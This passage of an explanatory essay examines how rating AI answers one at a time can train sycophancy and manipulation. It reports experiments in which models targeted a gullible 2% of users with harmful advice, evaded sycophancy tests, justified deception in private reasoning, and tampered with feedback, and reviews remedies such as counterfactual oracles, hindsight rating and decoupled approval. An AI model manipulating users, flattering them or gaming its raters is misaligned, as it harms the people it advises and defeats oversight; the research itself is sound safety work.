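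Williams and colleagues then tested what happens when most users give sensible ratings. They made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement, and described those users in the background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model, still trained on one reply at a time, learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so its average behavior across all users would have looked almost normal.

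The researchers point out that an annotator offers some protection against this. The model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But annotators can share weaknesses, as the people with three minutes per question did.

The researchers' safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even at 75% of the total. In another test, a second model removed harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about success but learned to nudge users away from booking, such as by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Like a rater, the filter could miss bad replies, and the assistant learned to give the kinds it missed. Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful models, and when only 2% of users were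 susceptible, the models' scores were no different from the untrained model's.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real users. The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had prompted them to, and the booking tool failed every time. The experiment shows what a model learns if users give such ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that this is still a concern, because a small minority of such users can be enough to teach a model this behavior.

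### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A version of this happened with real users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Two days later, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage while it prepared a rollback, which began the next day.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data were one of several changes in the update, along with newer data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't say what that signal was.

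An example with invented scores shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If training uses a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering reply gets the higher score once thumbs ratings make up more than 40% of the weight.

The launch also shows how choosing between finished versions can reinforce the effect of the ratings. Small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company followed the users' preference. It later called this the wrong decision.

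The episode is less precise evidence than the experiments, because OpenAI published no before-and-after figures for approval and accuracy, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes. But the episode does show that a large developer's ordinary process can produce an assistant that pleases users at their expense, and that users can rate such an assistant favorably.

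OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Advocates of a short horizon recommend roughly the opposite. As with the driver's two ratings, weighting long-term satisfaction more favors honest answers only where users later find out that an answer was bad.

### How much of this comes from ratings

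Language models may learn some of their tendency to agree before any answers are rated, because they train on text in which people often defer to each other. Researchers have disagreed for years about when sycophancy appears. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that place its origin in the initial training on text, in the later stage when a model imitates example answers, or in the stage that uses preferences.

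Part of the confusion, they argue, is that researchers count how often a model changes its answer, which depends on both how hard a suggestion pushes and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measure the two separately. Suppose that, before anyone makes a suggestion, a model gives "stone" a probability of 0.70 and "worn pads" 0.10. Its lead, measured as the difference of the logarithms, is ln(0.70/0.10), or about 1.95. If the driver then adds "I think it's the pads" and the two probabilities become equal, the suggestion has pushed by 1.95, and any stronger push would change the answer. A model that began with 0.95 and 0.01 has a lead of 4.55, so the same push would not change its answer. Both models respond equally to the driver, but counting changed answers would make the first look sycophantic and the second independent.

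Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from raw language models to finished releases. Each had 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions and varied who made the suggestion, from a professor in the field to a stranger who is nearly always wrong.

The raw language models already deferred to suggestions and gave a professor more weight than an unreliable source, so ratings can't have caused those tendencies. But raw models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its raw counterpart, no matter how firmly the answers were held. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as ones they had barely preferred, whereas a model that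 was weighing evidence would have kept more of the firm ones.

Some of the versions that showed this second habit had only been trained to imitate example answers and had not yet been trained on anyone's preferences, so the habit can develop without ratings. Ratings might still contribute indirectly, because developers sometimes take example answers from existing assistants, which may have been trained on ratings.

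When a model gives in to a user's objection, it goes along with a wrong answer the user already believes rather than persuading them of it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that sycophancy research doesn't measure how people perceive the answers, so it can't show whether anybody became more confident in a false belief. The research is better evidence of a system exploiting beliefs that people already hold, which rating each answer separately also doesn't prevent.

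The 2026 measurements don't establish whether the problem has shrunk in the leading assistants, because they were made on far smaller models. They also can't be compared directly with earlier figures, which came from different questions and scoring. In 2023, for example, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged it, and that a wrong suggestion lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%, with GPT-4 the least affected of the five assistants tested. Even a clear fall on a standard test would leave some doubt, because the model that targeted 2% of its users looked normal on such tests.

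Random errors in reward models may be part of the explanation, but they alone don't account for the results of the reading and programming experiments. People would usually notice a problem with an answer that scored well only by accident, yet the human raters in those experiments accepted the misleading answers.

### Planning, or repeating what scored well

A model could produce all of these findings without setting out to persuade anyone. In the reading task, the model usually had not seen the part of the story that contained the answer, so it was not hiding an answer it knew. Some of its arguments got higher scores from the reward model than others, and training made those arguments more likely.

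Targeting the gullible 2% may take less calculation than it seems to, because the model only has to find a detail that goes along with high ratings for harmful advice. In another version of the therapy experiment, Williams and colleagues removed the descriptions of gullible users and gave the susceptible half a fondness for red and the others a fondness for blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones, even though liking red has nothing to do with being easy to manipulate.

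Some evidence points the other way. Williams and colleagues let a model trained with 10% susceptible users write private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. In this reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own good. In rare cases it gave a harmful motive without claiming to help the user. When the researchers confronted it about treating users differently, it sometimes admitted to tailoring its replies.

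The researchers are cautious about this, partly because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its reply. They think training mostly taught the model to use its reasoning to justify whatever had earned high ratings, much as people find reasons for what they already want to do. Even if the habit came before the justifications, someone reading the reasoning to catch manipulation could miss it, because the reasoning would sound well-meant.

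Planning should matter more when training rewards effects on later replies. Only the setting with users considering a harmful act clearly rewarded such effects, and over two replies at most. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve, so the result is weak evidence that training over longer conversations is harmless.

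## How much harm a single persuasive answer can do

A system that has learned to win approval for wrong answers may still do little damage with each one. If the driver believes that the brake pads have worn out and pays for new ones, the mistake affects one car. Training didn't reward the answer for making the driver easier to convince next week, so any such effect is an accident. The noise will also continue, and a mechanic who takes the wheel off will find the stone causing it. People have always had to deal with advisers who oversell, and they can mostly handle them.

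This defense assumes that one answer changes people's views only slightly or briefly, and that someone is there to correct them. Researchers have measured how much AI-written arguments change people's views and how long the change lasts.

### One message and a conversation

The largest experiments concern political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after talking with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Others read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 and could not reply, which is the closest these experiments come to a single rated answer.

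The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. They moved opinions further than the written argument did, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Those gaps were 2.9 and 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, so the written argument, a single message, must have moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as far as a conversation did.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools studies comparing language models with human persuaders, found no significant difference between eight one-message designs and four interactive ones. With only twelve cases, though, the analysis could have missed a real difference.

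In a later preprint that used only conversations, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders argue for the same ten UK policy positions, without telling listeners which they were talking to. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Others were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

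| Persuader | Format | Average shift in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 (2025 experiments) | One 200-word message | about 7 |
| The same models (2025 experiments) | Conversation | about 10 |
| Six leading AI models (2026 experiments) | Conversation | about 13 |
| Elite debaters (2026 experiments) | Conversation | 8.3 |
| Professional canvassers (2026 experiments) | Conversation | 6.9 |
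| Randomly chosen laypeople (2026 experiments) | Conversation | 4.7 |

The two sets of experiments used different issues and control groups, so rows from different sets are only roughly comparable. Still, one short message from an AI model in 2025 persuaded people about as much as a conversation with a professional canvasser.

The AI's lead over the humans seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. A written answer has no such limit, and the nearly 2,000 words the AI wrote in a typical conversation are about the length of an ordinary research summary. Neither study tested whether a single message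 of that length would persuade as well as the conversation did.

### Training for persuasion made the claims less accurate

The 2025 experiments also included a kind of per-answer selection. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method rewarded persuasion directly, whereas a rater's approval rewards it only when it improves the rating.

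With open models, this selection moved opinions 2.3 points further and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained heavily. Other changes reduced accuracy more. An instruction to rely on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight the researchers tried, but with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o it cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its claims were 12.5 points less accurate.

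The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average combination made between five and six, and 16% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average combination.

Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent its information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, true or false, and the models became less reliable as they made more of them. So a system under this kind of pressure can become less truthful even if lying has no advantage in itself, as long as it gains more from adding a claim than it loses when the claim is wrong.

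In the 2026 experiments, listeners were almost no more likely to feel that a persuader had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones. These listeners were not paid raters checking answers, but they seem to have caught very few of the inaccurate claims.

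### How much of the effect remains

Most of the shift fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

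The case that a single persuasive answer does little harm is fairly strong for opinions on public policy. One message moves the average reader by 7 points, and if that effect fades as the effects of conversations do, perhaps 1 point would be left within a year.

The results are harder to apply to questions like the driver's. The models were instructed to persuade, whereas a question-answering system trained on ratings would learn to do so only as far as its raters reward it. But people usually have some opinion about public policy and have heard arguments on both sides, while the driver probably has no opinion about what is causing the noise. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among listeners who knew less about the issue. People's views of famous politicians may move less. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes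 a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes of conversation moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris.

Both sets of researchers doubt that many people would sit through a long political argument with a machine unless someone paid them to. This limit matters much less for a system that people choose to consult, because the driver already has a question and wants to believe the answer.

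### The same habit with every asker

Training gives a model habits that affect everyone who asks it a question. Suppose that in one year 100,000 drivers with a stone behind the brake disc ask a model about the noise, and its answers persuade half of them to spend $100 each on pads they don't need, for a total loss of $5 million. A mechanic with the same bad habit who saw 100 such cars would cost customers $5,000. The model's total is larger even though no single answer is worse than the mechanic's and none was written to help another.

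Different mechanics also make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a city, while one system's mistakes all point the same way. A 7-point shift in opinion is trivial in one reader but could matter in a close vote if several million readers shifted in the same direction, even for only a few weeks.

Other sources protect people only if they are independent. A driver who asks a second assistant may get the same answer, because similar annotators rated its answers. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that users now ask chatbots to settle public arguments, so even a search for other opinions may turn up text from similar systems.

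### Raters who carry a belief into later ratings

An answer that persuades a rater can also affect how that rater scores later answers. Suppose the annotator who catches 40% of errors reads several confident answers that dismiss gravel roads as a coincidence, and comes to believe that grinding nearly always means worn pads. The annotator's catch rate falls to 20%. The average reward for the confident false answer then rises from 0.58 to 0.74, above the hedged true answer's 0.70, so training starts to favor the false answer.

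Training gave none of the earlier answers credit for this change. In the causal diagrams it is a side effect, so an analysis of incentives will not reveal it, and a one-answer horizon neither rewards nor prevents it. Selection among many trained versions could reward it, as in the experiments with an outer loop. Answers can also improve an annotator's judgment. An annotator who learns from a good answer that gravel can lodge behind a disc will catch more errors afterwards, and training gives no credit for that either.

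The one-month figure from the 2025 study suggests that a belief could last long enough to affect later ratings, since annotators may rate related answers for weeks. Developers can dilute the effect by spreading questions over many annotators, but this helps much less if the system repeats the same false claim to all of them than if they pick up different false beliefs. In that case, a reward model trained on their ratings would keep the mistake after the annotators had forgotten it. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations with AI make the effects last or build up.

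### Decisions that can't be undone

The fading of a persuasive effect protects only people who haven't yet acted on it. In a 2026 experiment separate from their political ones, Hackenburg and colleagues had people talk for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. People then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either, but the charity still had the money from the first round.

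Giving a pound to a good cause does no harm, and the researchers acknowledge that the stakes were low. But people also ask whether to show a lump to a doctor, or whether a car is safe to drive down a mountain tonight, and then a wrong belief that lasts an hour may be enough to cause harm. Averages can also understate the effect on yes-or-no choices. Among people who began the 2026 political experiments opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human persuaders.

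A system that gives many answers is likely to give some that lead to irreversible decisions. If one answer in 100,000 does, a system that gives 10 million answers a day will lead to 100 such decisions a day.

A system rated on each answer separately gains nothing from a later crash or missed diagnosis, so it has no reason to look for the decisions where a false belief would do the most harm. A system trained on long-run results might steer people toward those decisions if doing so raised its reward. A system rated one answer at a time gives false answers to dangerous questions only as often as raters reward false answers to questions of that kind.

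### When one answer takes hours of work

An answer about brakes is a paragraph long, but developers also want systems that work on a research task for hours before handing over a result. One rating of that result can cover a great deal of work.

In MONA, a step ends whenever the system gets a response it could react to, so an assistant that searches the web, runs code and reads the output has taken many steps before it writes its report. If a rater gives the report one score, and training uses that score to reinforce everything the assistant did, this is per-answer approval but not one-step training, because each search and each piece of code gets credit for its contribution to the final score.

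Suppose a delivery company asks an assistant whether its 400 vans need new brakes. The assistant samples the repair records, decides what counts as worn, analyzes the data and writes a conclusion. Choosing a tidy but unrepresentative sample makes the conclusion look firmer, much as writing trivial tests made it easier for code to pass in MONA's programming experiment. Training on a single score for the whole report would reward that choice. Schemes that a one-answer horizon was supposed to rule out are therefore possible again if they fit inside one job.

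Even a text written in one go leaves some room for this. The warning about dishonest garages, which lost the system 0.15 on Monday and gained it 0.20 on Friday, could appear on page 2 of a long report that advises against an inspection on page 20. A single score for the whole report would cover both pages. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a chain of steps is harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the system can react to what happens along the way. They add that very long or consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate.

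### Making the step smaller

They advise making each step as large as the rater can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than one in which the system could do something unacceptably dangerous. This might allow long steps for a weak system, but a system far more capable than people might require very short ones, and they don't know how short.

David Lindner gave Filan a similar rule, which is to choose the longest step in which the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research task, he imagined rating the system's approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. Accurate evaluation and limited damage are separate requirements. The answer about worn pads can't cause a catastrophe, but the annotator can't evaluate it. A one-line command that wipes a company's records is easy to evaluate, but it should be rated before anyone runs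 it.

Lindner suggests choosing the length of a job by working out in advance what harm a system could do in a given time and testing how well raters judge work of different lengths. A developer could plant errors in jobs that take ten minutes, an hour and a day, then use the longest length at which raters still catch enough of them.

Shorter steps take more work to rate. An eight-hour job divided into one-hour steps needs eight scores instead of one, and for seven of them the rater has to predict how useful the work will turn out to be. Lindner told Filan that this approval is expensive to produce and agreed that the expense probably outweighs what developers save on computation. He also saw a benefit in some experiments, where systems found good first steps more easily and explored from there.

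The rater's forecasts create a different problem because, as Ngo argued, an accurate forecast can include later manipulation. Shortening the steps therefore leaves less room for schemes within each step but relies more on the rater's foresight between steps.

A developer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole job. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts the rewards of the next few steps in full and uses approval for everything after that. Unlike a discount factor, this gives no direct credit for rewards past a fixed point, but those rewards can still affect training indirectly. If Monday's answer gets credit for Tuesday's rating, and Tuesday's answer gets credit for Wednesday's, then Wednesday's rating shapes what the system does on Tuesday, which affects Monday's training. Farquhar and colleagues find these effects hard to predict but expect them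 to be milder than those of ordinary long-run training.

It is also unclear how much a short horizon reduces ability. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that some opening moves discovered by Go programs look bad to people until they play the position forward about ten moves, while a typical game lasts about 200. If other work is similar, a rater who looks a short way ahead could recognize most good strategies. He proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its rater. Lindner liked the idea, but it remained a proposal.

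Rating smaller steps may not do much to prevent persuasion. When Lindner explained his rule, Filan remarked that a system doesn't need long to corrupt a rater's judgment through sycophancy. In the 2025 experiments, the 200-word written argument moved opinions by about 7 points. Dividing a long report into pages helps a rater who would have lost track of the argument, but an annotator who can't see the brake pads through the wheel is no better at judging one sentence about their wear than a whole page.

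## Changing what the rater sees and when the rating is given

Shortening the step doesn't help a rater who can't check even one sentence, so some researchers blame the rating and not the horizon. A one-answer horizon removes the routes by which an answer could raise later rewards, but it leaves this chain untouched:

answer → rater's belief → rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that advice does good or harm through what people do after reading it, so a rater who scores it immediately has to predict the results, and the advice has already influenced that prediction. Training therefore favors advice that makes people expect good results. They observed what they call "positive illusion", in which the system exaggerates an option's good points and plays down or omits the bad ones.

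A developer who accepts all of this can still rate each answer separately. The proposed remedies change who or what gives the score, what the scorer has read beforehand, or how long the scorer waits before scoring.

| Change to the rating | Effect on the chain | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Score some answers that nobody reads | Cuts answer → belief for those answers | A correct answer from another source |
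| Score closeness to an answer the rater wrote independently | Cuts answer → belief | A rater who can write a good answer |
| Score after the consequences | Weakens belief → rating | Real or simulated consequences |
| Score a different answer from the one delivered | Cuts the delivered answer's effect on its own score | A rater whose scores all shift equally |
| Ignore effects that run through belief | Cuts belief → rating in the training objective | Another route from answer to rating |
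| Give the rater a critic or an opposing debater | Keeps both arrows, but adds another influence on belief | Criticism that hurts false answers more than true ones |

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. The paper assumes, with deliberate pessimism, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle rewarded in the ordinary way would give that answer.

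The counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Everitt and colleagues draw it as two causal influence diagrams in their 2019 paper on intervention incentives. After submitting a question, the developers toss a biased coin. If it lands heads, the system enters read mode, where people read the answer and may act on it, but the reward is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. The diagram for this mode has no arrows into the reward.

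If the coin lands tails, the system goes into reward mode, where nobody reads the answer. Once the developers know the truth, a machine compares it with the answer and gives a reward of 1 or −1. This diagram has no arrow from the answer to the state of the world. The system would still gain if it could make its answer come true, but an unread answer can't influence anybody.

Suppose the coin comes up tails for one driver in a hundred, and that driver doesn't see the answer. A mechanic takes the wheel off and records "stone", and the machine scores the answer against this fixed label. Neither the catch rate nor a remark that explains away the gravel road affects the score. The other 99 drivers read answers from a system that learned only from cases like the hundredth.

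For numerical questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the system's answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise. S can be −(F − o)², which penalizes large misses more than small ones. The average of this score is highest when o equals the expected value of F, so the system does best by reporting its honest estimate. More precisely, it does best by estimating what F would be if nobody read the answer.

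### Predictions that change what they predict

The condition that nobody reads the answer matters for predictions about share prices and company profits, but not for predictions about brake pads, which wear at the same rate whatever anyone predicts. In both their 2019 papers, Everitt and colleagues use the example of a trusted system that forecasts a company's collapse. Investors lose confidence and the company goes bankrupt, so a system with the ordinary reward for accuracy gets the full reward for a prediction that it made true.

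Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read a forecast. If people read one, the profit became 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. A small neural network trained only on unread forecasts learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but its error did not go to zero when people did.

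Under the same rule, a published forecast o for a company with an original profit of 6 comes true when o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5. A system scored in the ordinary way, after publication, would therefore do best by forecasting 10.5, because investors' reactions would make that forecast come true. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which misses the outcome after publication by 1.8. Across the 26 companies, forecasts that would be perfect if nobody read them would miss the outcome after publication by 3.75 on average.

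Removing the incentive introduces this error, but for some questions the error does no harm. If a system warns that a bridge will fail by March and engineers repair it in response, the repair makes the warning false. A system scored after people read its warnings would lose reward for this one, even though it was useful. Scoring the system only on unread warnings avoids that penalty.

The reward mode can also be purely hypothetical. In their other 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues draw two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does, and connect the reward only to the second. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a counterfactual oracle on a related principle. His systems choose the action that would do best in a model that deliberately differs from the real world, then perform it in the real one. This way, developers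 don't have to withhold answers, but the protection depends on the system actually using that model to choose its actions.

### Why somebody else must supply the right answer

If a person scores an unread answer, they must first read it, so the answer can again influence the score by changing what they believe. If a reward model scores it, that model was trained on ratings from people who read answers before judging them. In his 2020 exchange with Ngo, Shah was unsure how anyone would build an automatic evaluator that a manipulative answer could not fool. A program that only checks whether an answer matches a recorded fact is safe from manipulation because its task is so limited.

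Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this restricts which questions can be asked. Asking whether a medical treatment will work produces useful answers only if somebody tests the treatment and records the result whenever the coin flip requires it. Counterfactual scoring still can't handle questions about the climate in 100 years or about which of two poems is better. Developers can use it mainly where they could have trained against known results anyway.

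When an answer goes unread, developers must also avoid asking the question again. If they ask a second oracle and read its answer, the first oracle may anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read the answer but limits what it can contain. The system chooses from a list that its developers consider safe, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". A system that can reply only "pads" or "stone" cannot call a gravel road a coincidence, so its answer has less influence on what the rater believes. But the annotator may still prefer the wrong word, and the driver loses the suggestion to look through the wheel, which made the better answer informative. The design also depends on a one-answer horizon, because a series of harmless answers can add up to a harmful message. Two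 oracles that can each choose among 32 messages (five bits) can together choose among 1,024.

### Scoring closeness to the rater's own answer

When a question has no recorded fact to compare against, the rater can write an answer without seeing the system's, and training rewards the system for coming close to it. Hubinger argued in the 2020 exchange that this keeps the important property of the counterfactual oracle, because no person looks at the output in order to score it. If the rater instead reads the output and then approves or disapproves, that property is lost, and behaving like a counterfactual oracle may no longer earn the highest score.

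He offered this as a counterexample to Ngo's argument about the novelist, in which the rater has to foresee how useful a paragraph will be and so foresees the propaganda too. A rater who writes the next paragraph independently never estimates the usefulness of the system's paragraph, so the system gets credit for propaganda only if the rater would have written it.

Most assistants are already trained partly by imitating example answers, and measurements by Yao and colleagues suggest that this training can teach them to give in to users' objections. Removing the reward for persuasion does not correct habits they learn from the examples.

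Training a system to match what annotators write also preserves their ignorance. An annotator who overlooks the gravel road 85% of the time will usually write that the pads are worn, and so will the system. But a remark that makes the error harder to notice earns credit only as often as annotators would write it themselves.

The main drawback is that people can recognize many good answers they could not write. Iterated amplification is meant to reduce this problem. In the version that Everitt and colleagues diagram, a person combines partial answers from weaker systems into a best guess, and a stronger system trains on that guess as if it were correct. The stronger system can then help with the next round. A mistake in one partial answer may do little harm, but a false assumption that many of them share will carry over into the combined answer.

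It is also hard to measure how close two answers are. "Your pads are worn" and "your pads are not worn" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, and a person who compares two long answers for meaning has to read both. Another participant in the exchange questioned whether such training would produce a system that predicts what the rater would do, since it might instead produce one that has adopted the rater's goals and pursues them in its own way.

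### Rating after the consequences

Liang and colleagues let people read the answer but change when they rate it. They compare two ways of estimating how much good a conversation has done. Let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation, and let EU(s, z) be the benefit they can expect if the world is in state s.

- The foresight value averages EU(s, z) over the states that the person now believes possible.
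- The hindsight value averages EU(s, z) over the states that a separate model of the world considers possible.

Both values depend on the person's state of mind because it determines what the person does next. It also determines how well things seem likely to turn out, but only in the foresight value. The separate model can be a language model that never sees the conversation. It may be mistaken about the world, but the answer can't make it more mistaken, so the system has no incentive to mislead it.

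Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A chatbot advised customers who were choosing among three products with hidden features, and could see the full table of features. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, chose a product or none, and then compared the service with that of another conversation. In ordinary training it judged right after the conversation, while in hindsight training it first found out something about how the purchase had turned out. The researchers also set up restaurant and course-advice versions, and collected 11,000 comparisons in each setting.

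Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true benefit fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three models were 8K, when none were. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none were.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the participant paid.

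| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

The top row shows that people who had just talked to the two chatbots were equally pleased with both, so a rater in their position could not have told the misleading one from the honest one.

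The gains came partly from a convenient setting, where a table of true features meant the simulated outcome was usually right. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so advice against buying could go uncorrected, as the warning about dishonest garages did. The rater also still remembers the conversation when giving the later score, so belief still affects the rating, though less. Liang and colleagues expect harder problems, with many stages between advice and result, to need simulations that adapt to each case.

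For the brakes, suppose a simulated driver rates an answer 0.90 if the noise goes away and 0.10 if it doesn't, and 0.80 if it goes away after the trouble of a visit to a mechanic. The hedged answer leads to the mechanic, who finds the cause whatever it is, so it earns 0.80. The confident false answer leads to new pads. If the simulator correctly treats the stone as the cause with probability r, that answer earns

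0.90 × (1 − r) + 0.10 × r = 0.90 − 0.80r.

This is the earlier formula with r in place of the annotator's catch rate c. The honest answer now wins if r is above 12.5%, down from 25% for c, because a visit to the mechanic ends well for the driver. More important, the system could lower c by dismissing the gravel road in its answer, but it can't lower r, since the simulator isn't given the answer.

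In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight may reduce sycophancy, which needs only one step, but that rating by outcomes rewards whatever leads to a good outcome score, including schemes the rater would never have approved in advance. In their loan experiment, for example, approval based on a frozen model's decisions brought back discrimination by nationality. They consider it safer for very capable systems to keep forward-looking ratings and use other methods against single-step hacks.

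The two experiments differ in what the outcome measured. In the shop, the outcome was whether the product met the customer's own requirement, which was what the designers wanted. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers wanted to exclude. Similarly, if a simulated driver reports that the noise has stopped, the brakes may have been repaired, or the driver may have taken advice to turn up the radio. Hindsight replaces the rater's mistaken forecast with a measure of success, which the system can exploit if the measure is poor. That risk should grow with the number of steps between the answer and the result.

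### Rating a different answer from the one delivered

A system can also corrupt the feedback it receives through what it does just before the rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action the system performs from the action the rater scores. At each step the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It performs one and asks the rater about the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the rated action.

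For example, suppose a plain answer deserves 0.70 and a flattering one deserves 0.60, and the system gives each half the time. Flattery puts the rater in a good mood, which adds 0.20 to the next score they give.

| What the rater scores | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered answer | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A separately drawn answer, where only delivered flattery affects mood | 0.80 | 0.70 |
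| A separately drawn answer, where flattery in the scored answer affects mood too | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, delivered flattery raises both averages by 0.10, so the plain answer still scores higher by the correct margin. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that if tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the system might ask about, the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering.

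They tried the method in a simulated three-dimensional room where an agent collected apples. The agent received its feedback through the distance between two blocks, which it could push. An ordinary long-horizon agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. A one-step agent trained on approval of the action it had just taken tampered in 18%. Separating the two actions brought this down to 6%, the same rate as an agent whose feedback didn't pass through the blocks, so the remaining 6% probably came from bumping into them. The 18% fits the usual account of a short horizon, since the one-step agent went for the apples and threw a block only if it came across one on the way.

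Question answering breaks the proof's assumption because the rater must read the answer they are scoring, so a persuasive passage raises the score of the answer that contains it rather than raising every answer's score equally. The bottom row of the table shows this case, and the flattering answer wins again. Beliefs that carry over from earlier reading also break the assumption. A rater who has come to think that grinding always means worn pads will score answers about pads higher and answers about stones lower. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering fall outside their assumption.

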